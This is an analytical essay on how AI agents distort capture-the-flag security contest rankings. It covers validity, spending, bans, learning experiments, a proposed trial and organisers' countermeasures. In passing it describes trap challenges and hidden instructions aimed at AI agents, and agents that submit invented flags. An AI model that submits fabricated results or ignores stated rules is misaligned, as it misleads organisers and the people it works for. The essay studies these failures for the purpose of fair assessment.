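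The explanation for one entry, lattice cryptography, was out of date from the start. It builds codes on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and designers intend it to withstand quantum computers. Macaulay and colleagues argued in mid-2026 that language models failed such challenges because they recombine familiar patterns and can't produce new mathematics. But Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, had produced new mathematics in May 2025.

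Agents may well have failed to solve lattice challenges in the contests that Macaulay and colleagues watched, but that doesn't show that future agents will fail too. All three lists also predate the December report that both Astra models had solved Zero Energy.

If the remaining challenges decide the order at the top, high ranks in April and December 2026 could reflect skill in quite different subjects, even at contests with identical categories. An employer would need to know which challenges a team solved, and when, to tell which skills its rank reflected.

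Organisers who choose challenges mainly because AI fails on them may also move contests further from real security work. A set of advanced lattice problems might have separated teams well in mid-2026, but it would have tested mathematical reasoning, which Coovert's panel ranked among the least important abilities. Flaws in business logic are more promising because players must understand what an application is supposed to do to find them, as penetration testers do. However, Macaulay and colleagues expect AI to become able to solve even these challenges as players publish solutions.

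## Score differences that come from time, money and AI models

A contest can cover all the right skills and still rank entrants partly by something else. This is construct-irrelevant variance, Messick's other threat to validity. In CTFs, it can come from finishing times, AI budgets, access to models and broken rules.

The share of variance that is construct-irrelevant depends on what the contest is meant to measure. Suppose that unaided skill accounts for 30% of the variance in a contest's scores, skill at directing AI for 25%, spending on AI for 25% and luck for 20%, and that these are unrelated to each other. The reliability is 0.8 whatever the contest is meant to measure. If the organisers want to measure unaided skill, skill at directing AI and spending make up an irrelevant 50%, but if they want to measure skill at directing AI, unaided skill and spending make up an irrelevant 55%.

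*The CTF scene is dead* argues that open contests also measure AI skill poorly, because most of the software for running agents on a contest is already free to download or easy to write with a model's help. If every team runs much the same software, AI skill explains less of the difference in their scores and spending explains more.

### Time

Psychometricians have long distinguished power tests from speed tests. Van der Linden (2009) takes the definitions in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* from a 1950 work by Gulliksen. A pure power test has a fixed number of items of varying difficulty and no time limit, and testers count the correct answers. A pure speed test has items so easy that everyone gets them right, and testers measure how long a person takes to finish a fixed number of them. Real tests mix the two. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* uses the term "speeded" for tests on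 which most people run out of time, although testers still count only correct answers.

The same CTF can be a different kind of test for different teams. It is close to a power test for a team that has run out of ideas by the second day, but speeded for a team still making progress when the contest closes. It is a speed test for teams that solve every challenge, as at least fifty did at picoCTF, because only their times differ.

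To find out what those times measure, testers need to separate a person's speed from the length of the task. Van der Linden does this with the equation

expected ln(t) = β − τ

Here t is the time spent on an item, β is the amount of work the item requires and τ is the person's speed. Raising τ by 0.69 halves the typical time. *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2005) models each person with both an ability θ, which governs whether the answers are right, and a speed τ, which governs how long they take. A separate part of the model describes how θ and τ are related across the population.

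This structure separates the tradeoff between speed and accuracy within one person from the relation between speed and ability across people. A person who hurries will usually make more mistakes, but abler people may be faster, slower or neither, and only data can settle which. Van der Linden also points out that test scores rank people by ability only if they all work at the same speed.

Teams that clear the same board have done the same work, so β cancels out and their times can be compared. Whether the faster team is also the abler one depends on the correlation ρ between speed and ability among the tied teams. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the faster of two teams is the abler is

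½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

That is 60% when ρ is 0.3 and 67% when it is 0.5. These figures assume that the organisers know each team's speed exactly, but they get only one finishing time per team from a contest.

Agents make that single time less informative. Suppose one team typically needs 20% less time than its rival on each of twenty equally long challenges. Suppose also that chance gives the natural log of solve time a standard deviation of 1, so a solve often takes anywhere from 0.4 to 2.7 times its typical length. If both teams work through the challenges one after another, lucky and unlucky solves partly cancel out, and the faster team finishes first about 70% of the time. If both start an agent on every challenge at once, each team's finishing time is the time of its slowest solve, and the faster team finishes first about 62% of the time.

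### Money

One team reportedly spent $8,000 on model credits at a single contest. Macaulay and colleagues don't give the team's place or its rivals' spending, so the figure doesn't show that the money improved its rank. They also report one player's view that a team with enough tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and rented servers can clear a contest in minutes.

Money could have this effect because a team can run many copies of an agent on the same challenge. The $8,000 is about 84 times what the strongest autonomous agent spent in the university contest described earlier. If one run has a 5% chance of finding a flag, 84 independent runs have a 99% chance of finding it at least once. Real runs are not independent, however, because if the model lacks an idea that the challenge requires, all 84 may fail in the same way.

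Once a single run nearly always succeeds, extra copies add few flags but still save time. If one team runs ten copies of an agent and its rival runs one, each of the eleven copies is equally likely to finish first. The team that paid for ten copies therefore gets the flag first ten times out of eleven, however good the people on either team are. In van der Linden's model, the extra copies would be indistinguishable from a rise in the team's speed.

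When teams score close to the maximum, Debono attributes the remaining differences between them to either luck or tokens. Adding up results over a season reduces the effect of luck but not of spending on tokens, so a season-long ranking could be more reliable than a single scoreboard without being a better measure of unaided skill.

Debono supports the argument with a chart in which the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten narrows at every level of contest. That is evidence of a ceiling, but it doesn't show whether luck or spending on tokens decides the tie-breaks. A better check would be whether the same teams win the tie-breaks across events. If the order keeps changing, luck is the better explanation. A stable order could be due to either spending or real differences in speed, and organisers would need to know what each team spent to determine which.

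### Models and rules

Having the right model can matter more than a large budget. On the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, a team limited to GPT-5.6 Sol might have spent far more than a team with either Astra model and still found nothing.

Scores also depend partly on when AI models happen to be released. Debono complains that organisers can spend months on a new challenge, and then a model released the day before the contest solves it from a single prompt. Teams that have access to that model and are willing to switch to it right away gain an advantage without becoming more skilled at security.

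When a contest bans AI, scores also depend on whether teams obey the ban. In September 2024, the competitive programming site Codeforces banned AI tools during its contests, but Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that the site can't verify whether contestants comply. Macaulay and colleagues consider strict rules without enforcement the most common failure in CTF policy, more common than permissive rules.

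On the twenty-challenge board, an average person who broke a ban by secretly using an AI that solves 90% of challenges would raise their expected score by 9.6 challenges. That is more than the 7.9-challenge gap between an average person and one at θ = 2 when neither uses AI. Among people of equal ability, breaking the ban spreads scores most when half of them obey it. So if everyone would use the same AI without a ban, a ban that half the field ignores can distort the ranking more than having no ban.

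### Whether the best players also use AI best

The best objection to this is that skilled people also get the most out of AI. They recognise a wrong answer sooner, give agents better leads and know which challenges deserve more tokens. In that case rank could still predict unaided skill, even though the AI did much of the work. At Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies, most of the top 25 teams had an account for an agent, which is consistent with this objection.

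A simple model shows when this works. Let an entrant's score be θ plus the help from AI plus luck, and let the help be cθ + m. The number c is positive if AI helps skilled people more and negative if it helps them less. The term m is an advantage from budget, choice of model or rule-breaking, which for now has nothing to do with skill. If θ has a standard deviation of 1, then

correlation of score with skill = (1 + c) ÷ √((1 + c)² + Var(m) + Var(luck))

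With a standard deviation of 0.5 for luck, this gives:

| Situation | c | Standard deviation of m | Correlation with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Equal access, AI helps skilled people more | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Unequal access, AI helps skilled people more | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Equal access, AI does most of what skill used to do | −0.8 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Unequal access, AI does most of what skill used to do | −0.8 | 1 | 0.18 |

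The second row gives the strongest form of the objection. If everyone has the same AI and skilled people use it better, the ranking follows skill more closely than it did without AI. The fourth row shows that equal access alone does not ensure this. When AI does most of the work for everyone, the remaining differences in skill are small compared with luck.

Evidence from other kinds of work mostly suggests that c is negative. Yao cites a call-centre study in which an AI assistant raised productivity most among novices and less skilled staff, and an experiment on professional writing in which ChatGPT narrowed the gap between workers. At NeuroGrid, too, the advantage of AI-assisted teams was smaller among the top 5% than in the whole field. But a ranking can still be informative when the gap narrows. Yao also cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues on hiring and start-up investment, in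 which applicants' access to ChatGPT reduced the accuracy of screening by only 4% to 9%. However, ChatGPT helped those applicants present themselves, whereas an agent in a CTF can complete the whole task.

As with the university club, a ranking may predict skill only as long as skilled people adopt AI sooner than others. Suppose 80% of strong players (θ = 2) but only 20% of average ones (θ = 0) use an agent that solves 90% of the challenges. On the twenty-challenge board, strong players would average 19.2 solves and average players 11.2. This gap of 8.0 is almost the same as before AI (7.9), so a recruiter who checked the ranking that season would find little wrong with it. If everyone has the agent by the next season, the gap falls to 0.8.

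Recruiters can speed up this change by relying on the ranking. Economists explain that a credential is valuable partly because less able people find it too hard to earn, so holding it is evidence of ability. When an agent can earn a high rank, people who could not earn one themselves have a reason to pay for the agent's tokens, and each person who does makes the rank less informative.

### What happens when the AI is taken away

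The direct way to check whether assisted results reflect unaided skill is to let people work with AI and then test them without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints rather than do the work, and a control group had no AI.

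During practice, pupils using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. When all the pupils then took an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss. Ranking the GPT Base and control groups by their practice grades would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by their exam scores.

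This is strong evidence against comparing people who used AI with people who didn't. It is weaker evidence against comparing people who all used the same AI, because the averages don't show whether the pupils who did best with GPT Base also did best in the exam.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found differences among people with the same assistant. In its second experiment, people worked on fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then on three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. (The first experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants probably left more weak participants in the AI group.) Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked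 for hints or clarification solved 76%. These two groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for correct answers, so low motivation may partly explain the results.

Programming is closer to security work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students took an average of 5.9 minutes to finish one task with AI and 11.4 without it. Immediately after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their submitted code, compared with 85% of the others. A tie-break on time would have favoured the AI group, even though it remembered less of its own work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with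 AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, and the losses were associated with delegating the work to AI.

AI can also improve unaided skill. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI while studying did better on a test that prohibited it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. When the researchers exclude students who did, the gain is 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identify rule-breaking. Assisted work can therefore raise or lower skill, and we can't tell which from a captured flag.

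Yao's study is the closest parallel to CTFs. It follows 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and identifies those who also reached the finals of two contests that prohibit AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he or she looked for a pattern that AI might leave in users' practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries.

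Among users who had not reached either final, those whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger tended to gain about 18 fewer rating points. The average gain for all users was about 300. Among the finalists there was no clear relation. For ICPC finalists who had started competing after GitHub released its coding assistant Copilot in 2021, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores in the AI-free final. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also prohibit AI and so had removed people who used it as a substitute for practice.

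The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The change in practice habits did not coincide with the release of ChatGPT, and the ICPC result depends on 67 people, each of whom was given the score of their three-person team. The difference between finalists and others also depends partly on which finalists stayed active on the site. If Yao is right, the objection holds for people who have already passed a test without AI. It would be much less useful to a recruiter looking at an open scoreboard, who doesn't yet know which entrants could pass such a test.

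### A trial for capture-the-flag contests

None of these experiments used CTF players. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines that researchers could use to design one that does. It warns that AI can raise scores on a poorly chosen measure without improving the human skill being studied. It also advises researchers to keep the model version constant, prevent the control group from secretly using AI, and plan separate analyses by skill level and AI experience. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, but these precautions address problems that have already appeared in CTFs.

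A suitable trial would begin with a supervised test without AI. Researchers would then sort players by their scores and experience with AI, and randomly assign the players at each level to one of four groups. The first group would have no AI, the second a fixed agent with a small budget, and the third the same agent with a large budget. Players in the fourth would choose and pay for their own AI, as players do now. Everyone would compete individually, under supervision, on the same new challenges, which the researchers would have tested beforehand to make sure the agent could not solve them all.

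A few days later, everyone would take another supervised test without AI, on different challenges. The main result would be the correlation between contest score and this later score:

- If it is much lower in the two fixed-agent groups than in the group without AI, the agent is hiding differences in skill even when access is equal.
- If it falls further when the researchers put both fixed-agent groups on one scoreboard, unequal budgets are adding to the problem.
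- If it is as high in the fourth group as in the group without AI, the objection is right for that season's players and models.

The fourth group is essential because the objection may depend on a link between players' skill and the AI they would have chosen, and random assignment breaks any such link. Retesting the groups several months later would show whether they had learned different amounts. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial with newer models, since a correlation found in one season could disappear in the next.

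The guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI. At that threshold, the trial would need about 267 people in each of its four groups, or 1,068 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.7 to 0.5. picoCTF alone draws many times that number, so recruiting enough players would probably be easier than supervising them.

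## Changes to contests and what each one restores

Without waiting for such a trial, organisers in 2026 wrote harder challenges, changed the scoring, banned AI, split their scoreboards and questioned teams about their solutions. These changes address different defects. A scoreboard can mislead because strong teams reach the maximum, because the challenges leave out part of the skill, because money or speed affects the order, or because nobody can tell who solved the challenges. Fixing one defect can leave the others in place or make them worse.

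### Harder challenges and steeper points

Harder challenges can break a tie as long as AI fails to solve them. Adding four challenges at b = 4 to the twenty-challenge board made the estimates for the strongest entrants much more precise, but that calculation assumed nobody had AI help. AI help makes each solve less informative about the person. Debono compares writing ever harder challenges to playing "difficulty chicken" with the AI companies, and thinks organisers can't keep up.

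Much of the harm from adding very hard challenges falls on beginners. An average person working alone (θ = 0) has about a 1 in 400 chance of solving a challenge at b = 4. On a board of fixed length, each such challenge replaces one that a beginner might have solved.

Some organisers instead exploit agents' weaknesses. Macaulay and colleagues describe a trap at Silly CTF, where a challenge warned that anyone who submitted its flag would be banned, then gave the flag. People heeded the warning, while agents told only to collect flags submitted the flag. The trap identifies unattended agents, but it stops working once players know about it. In *CTFs and AI*, the Ph0wn organiser estimates that hidden instructions telling an AI not to solve a challenge work for a couple of months.

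Organisers can also change how challenges are scored. According to Debono, KalmarCTF and LakeCTF used steeper scoring curves so that one challenge solved by people could outweigh many solved by AI. Suppose a contest has twenty challenges, and so many teams use AI to solve nineteen of them that those nineteen fall to their minimum value. One team solves all nineteen with AI. Another works by hand, solves eight of the nineteen and is the only team to solve the twentieth, worth 500 points. The AI team wins by 1,900 to 1,300 if the minimum is 100 points, but loses by 580 to 190 if the minimum is 10.

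But first place now depends on a single challenge, so luck matters more. A beginner who improves from eight easy solves to twelve gains only 40 points. If a new model solves the twentieth challenge for everyone, that challenge's value also falls to 10 points and the tie returns.

### Scoring without a fixed maximum

OtterSec has committed $100,000 to contests that try something other than ordinary Jeopardy scoring. Debono wants scores to reflect how well a solution performs against other teams' solutions, not only whether it works. In June 2026 Debono ran one such challenge, minions-in-16k, a first-person shooter in which teams had to figure out how the game and its network messages worked, then write cheats and bots to beat other players. One team noticed a weakness in a rival's bot and ambushed it from above.

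Because a team's result depends on its opponents, a stronger team can always overtake the leader, as in the Agent Island game described earlier. Debono judged that the leaderboard reflected each team's effort well, but gave no separate measure of effort to compare it with. Game tactics also affected the result, as Debono acknowledged, so a team could understand the program perfectly and still lose to a better ambush. Debono also acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to design a similar contest for web, cryptography or binary exploitation.

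The format also allows AI. Debono hopes that, in a complicated enough game, a person will notice an advantage that rivals and their models miss. The score can't show whether a person or a model noticed it.

King-of-the-hill contests use similar scoring. Teams submit something like a bot or a patch, and the platform runs the submissions against each other in rounds, awarding points in each. Debono objects that adding up points from every round penalises a team that spends longer finding a better solution, and suggests counting only a team's best rounds or giving later rounds more weight.

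HFCTF, a Canadian contest, tried king-of-the-hill scoring and extra points for first solves on 29–30 October 2026. Hackfest's *HFCTF 2026* (2026) describes a 24-hour event in Quebec City for teams of six. In *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*, the team lead, dax (2026), reports that most players preferred the usual scoring. King of the hill occupied one member of each team for the whole event. Some players thought first-solve points were unfair because, with 139 challenges available, the points depended mostly on which challenge a team happened to open first. This complaint is about accuracy as well as enjoyment, because it means luck affected the scores.

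### Attack/defence and other new content

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Alias Robotics urges organisers to keep Jeopardy contests only as archives and as tests for AI systems, and to make attack/defence the new standard. It argues that defending a live service, adapting repairs and dividing resources under pressure are hard to automate. Attack/defence adds some of the defensive work that Jeopardy contests lack, and the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition adds more. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes professionals attacking a network while student teams try to stop them and lose points for stolen data.

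The claim that this work resists automation is much weaker. At the Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven computer systems attacked one another and repaired their own software without human operators (Shapira, 2026, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*). Anthropic's *cyber competitions* reports that Claude came sixth of nine in a regional round of the collegiate defence contest in March 2025, and solved nothing at PlaidCTF a week later. PlaidCTF attracts stronger players, but at that time a hard Jeopardy contest was clearly more resistant to AI than this defence contest.

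Alias Robotics relies partly on Balassone and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Cybersecurity AI*. They ran 23 15-minute attack/defence matches between teams of agents based on Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had one attacking agent, one defending agent and an identical server. The agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of 46 attempts, but in only 23.9% of the 46 did they also keep their services fully available. They broke into the opposing server in 28.3%. No human teams took part, so the study can't show that people are better at this. The agents also needed some human guidance.

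Attack/defence contests can have a ceiling too. In these matches, a team could earn at most 300 points for flags and 200 for keeping its services available. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and in nine of those both teams kept full availability and captured nothing. Frequent draws are unsurprising between identical agents in such short matches, and longer contests offer more chances to score. But availability points decided ten of the eleven matches that had a winner. Defending agents often lost these points by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, so the winner was usually the team that did less damage to its own server.

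Debono objects that attack/defence scores also depend on factors unrelated to finding flaws. A team needs at least a handful of people to compete. It also benefits from knowing how to exploit the scoring rules, and from preparing tools that disguise its repaired programs or automatically copy rivals' attacks. Debono argues that these advantages can matter more than finding the best attack or writing the best repair, and that AI makes such preparation more powerful. Preparation could therefore explain part of the wide gaps at the 2026 DEF CON final.

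The format suits a contest meant to compare agents. 千龙网's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026) reports on a final in Hong Kong on 23 August 2026, where AI agents designed by 40 of the original 290 teams competed in a simulated attack/defence contest. A high rank there is evidence of skill at building agents, and the organisers don't present it as anything else.

Organisers can also add missing content without changing the format. At the International Capture The Flag competition in March 2026, 16 of the 39 challenges for high-school teams concerned AI agents, according to iCTF (2026). These challenges cover more of what security staff now need to know, but they are no better than other challenges at showing whether a person or an AI solved them.

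### Supervised finals

Supervision addresses doubt about who did the work. Macaulay and colleagues report that the UK Cyber Team gave finalists locked-down virtual laptops that didn't allow copying and pasting. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, and the organisers detected this by inspecting network traffic.

LakeCTF, a contest hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, banned AI from its 2026 final. According to EPFL (2026), 80 people in ten teams spent eight hours on about 20 challenges. Scores ranged from 657 to 1,843 with no ties, although only 14 points separated the top two teams. Players and organisers welcomed the ban.

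A ban on AI that people obey can also remove a ceiling, because entrants without AI solve fewer challenges. LakeCTF's spread of scores fits that prediction, but without a comparable final that allowed AI, we can't tell how much difference the ban made. The ban also didn't ensure that every challenge measured security skill, since teams earned some flags by playing arcade games and by fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string.

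LakeCTF's ban was less secure than the British one. In LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, the organisers say they "won't" enforce it. They let players use their own computers, which could run an AI model offline, and trusted players to follow the rule. They preferred a complete ban to a partial one because everyone could understand it, and because a rule allowing only free models would weaken as those models improved.

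Chess is a longer-standing precedent, since computer programs have played better than the best people for about twenty years. Players may not consult them during a game. International ratings and titles come from games supervised by an arbiter, and the programs compete in separate championships. A chess rating therefore still measures a person's play, even though players train with these programs every day.

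Limits on tools are harder to enforce in CTFs than in chess. A chess player can leave every computer outside the room, but a CTF player needs one to compete. Investigators can also compare the record of a chess game with a program's choices, whereas a flag is the same string whether a person or an AI found it. Debono notes that other competitive fields have traditionally met in person to enforce such limits.

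Most teams in a supervised CTF final get there through an unsupervised qualifier. Davison (2026) reports in *Finalists for SAS CTF qualifiers announced* that Kaspersky's SAS CTF chose eight finalists from more than 1,100 participants for a final in Bali on 20–23 October 2026. Even a perfectly supervised final can rank only the teams that qualify. If agents in a qualifier leave each of the eight best unaided teams with a 50% chance of advancing, on average four of them will reach the final, and the best team will miss it half the time.

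Macaulay and colleagues explain the problem by comparing the reward for breaking a rule with the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. If a team values a place in the final at 1 unit and would count a ban as a loss of 3, breaking the rule is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below one in three. Supervisors in a room can probably keep it above that, but online organisers often can't. Debono suggests short contests without AI in which players share their screens. That would help, though a player could still have a second computer out of view.

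### Separate and declared divisions

KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had made little use of language models, and listed those teams on a separate scoreboard without prizes. sylvie (2026), in *ritsec 2026*, thinks that without prizes, teams had no real reason to lie. Macaulay and colleagues see the lack of prizes as a weakness, because it also gives teams little reason to enter. Jammy, whom they interviewed, described a human-only division at one event that attracted little interest because it had no prizes. Both points are sound, since prizes would attract more honest players and more cheats to a human scoreboard. Organisers who offer prizes therefore also need checks.

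The best evidence that players want a division without AI comes from HFCTF, where about twice as many signed up for the no-AI division as for the AI one. The sign-ups don't show how many players kept to the rules. The event was in person, so organisers could question teams they suspected. They rarely had to, but dax writes that some challenge designers were uncomfortable doing so. Some players also found the rules unclear about what counted as giving an AI material from a challenge.

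Both HFCTF divisions had essentially the same challenges, because separate sets would have meant far more work for volunteers. Organisers can therefore compare how often each division solved a particular challenge. The comparison is imperfect because players chose their division, and those who chose AI may differ in skill. Ties and unequal spending remain problems in the AI division.

Declarations are easier to run than separate divisions. But the "human-led" label at the 2026 DEF CON qualifier could describe very different teams, from one that used an agent for small jobs to one that occasionally redirected an agent doing nearly everything. Midnight Sun instead limited AI use. Finalists could ask an AI for general advice but could not give it the text of a challenge. As far as Macaulay and colleagues know, nobody actively enforced this rule.

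UMass CTF created its "Old Fashioned" division partly because some teams felt forced to use agents to keep up. A separate board relieves that pressure within the event. But because UMass sends only its Regular results to CTFtime, teams that care about the world ranking still have a reason to use agents.

### Checks after the flag

In April 2026, RITSEC CTF banned players from using AI to solve challenges and disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. Its lead challenge writer, sylvie, designed several challenges to take a capable person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time. Organisers looked more closely at teams with very fast solves but did not disqualify anyone for speed alone.

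Most disqualifications were for submitting invented flags. A model that can't solve a challenge may guess a flag that fits the theme, and a careless player submits it. Organisers also asked teams they suspected to explain their solutions. Players who had done the work usually answered with enthusiasm and opinions about the challenge, while many others sent polished text that an AI had clearly written.

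Macaulay and colleagues, who call the event RitzSec, put more emphasis than sylvie on interviews with the top teams and compulsory write-ups from teams eligible for prizes. They also say the bans came after the contest, whereas sylvie describes some during it. In both accounts, organisers combined several kinds of evidence.

About twenty teams appealed and one succeeded. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish an error rate, because the organisers judged the appeals themselves and most disqualified teams did not appeal. The organisers probably missed many more rule-breaking teams than they wrongly banned. Sylvie reviewed only the top 15 to 20 teams every few hours during the event, and roughly the top 50 and some leading student teams after it. A team that checked its AI's flags before submitting them would also have avoided the most common reason for disqualification.

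Enforcing the AI ban disqualified 28 of the 36 CTFtime top-50 teams that entered, so winning against the remaining teams is different from winning against the full field. Some members of the disqualified teams had followed the rules while their teammates secretly used AI. The ban also did not prevent the tie at the top.

BYUCTF had similar trouble in 2026. According to *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard*, its organisers published the scoreboard days late and had to ban 65 teams for cheating before they could list ten they considered clean. They disqualified very few teams the year before, though they may not have looked as hard.

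### What an explanation adds

Unlike a flag, an explanation can show which clues a player noticed, which ideas failed and why the attack worked. In the earlier example of an AI that solves half the challenges, only about 37% of flags came from entrants who could have solved the challenge alone. Suppose 90% of those entrants can answer questions about the solution, compared with 10% of the other entrants. If only flags from entrants who answer correctly count, about 84% of the counted flags come from people who could have solved the challenge alone.

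The questions have to be hard for AI to answer on a player's behalf. If 60% of the other entrants can pass a written check because an AI writes their explanation, the figure falls to 47%. Oral answers are harder to fake, especially if the examiner changes a detail of the program and asks whether the attack would still work. A player could still study an AI's solution overnight and explain it well, which would show understanding but not the ability to find the flaw.

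Interviews also take time. At ten minutes per solution and two solutions per team, questioning 50 teams takes about 17 hours, and questioning 800 takes about 267. Nervous players and those working in a second language may score lower than their security skill warrants. But many security jobs involve explaining flaws, so a contest that scores explanations also measures a job skill that most scoreboards leave out.

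CyLab is developing picoCTF challenges that require players to explain their method and its limits, along with badges for progress through a course of study. It also plans more local events, such as Classroom CTF, where students can see one another work and agree on rules about AI. The global scoreboard will stay, but CyLab will give less weight to global rank as evidence of learning.

CyLab is still working out how to distinguish badges for sustained effort from badges for competence. It argues that a long record of progress is better evidence than one contest, but an AI agent could also complete months of online exercises for a student. A badge would therefore have to require a supervised test to show unaided skill. Classroom events provide some supervision, but first place in one class means little to an outsider unless other classes attempt the same challenges.

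The table compares these changes by the defects they address. The available outcome data are scores, bans, sign-ups and players' opinions. None of these contests' organizers have compared their new ranking with the same people's results on a separate supervised test.

| Change | Ceiling | Missing content | Irrelevant causes of score | Who solved it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder challenges | Raises it until AI catches up | Depends on the challenges | Little effect | No help | Contest results |
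| Steeper points | Helps while some challenges have few solves | No help | Reduces the value of easy AI solves, but adds luck | No help | In use; no measured effect |
| Relative scoring | Removes the fixed maximum | Can add new tasks | Can add game tactics and luck | No help | OtterSec's account of one challenge; HFCTF survey |
| Attack/defence | Often raises it | Adds defence | Adds team size and preparation | No help | DEF CON scores; 23 matches between AI agents |
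| Supervised final without AI | Can lower scores enough to separate teams | No help | Removes most AI spending | Strong evidence for finalists only | LakeCTF scores; one breach caught at a UK final |
| Separate or declared divisions | Little help where AI is allowed | No help | Helps if teams are honest | Depends on honesty and checks | HFCTF sign-ups and survey |
| Checks after the flag | No direct help | No help | Removes some rule-breakers | Helps near the top | Bans at RITSEC and BYUCTF |
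| Scored explanations | Can separate tied teams | Adds communication | Can favour confident speakers | Stronger if oral | Proposal; picoCTF is developing it |
| Badges and classroom events | Badges replace rank with a standard | Depends on the course | Classroom rules can limit AI | Needs supervision | Mostly proposals; picoCTF is developing them |
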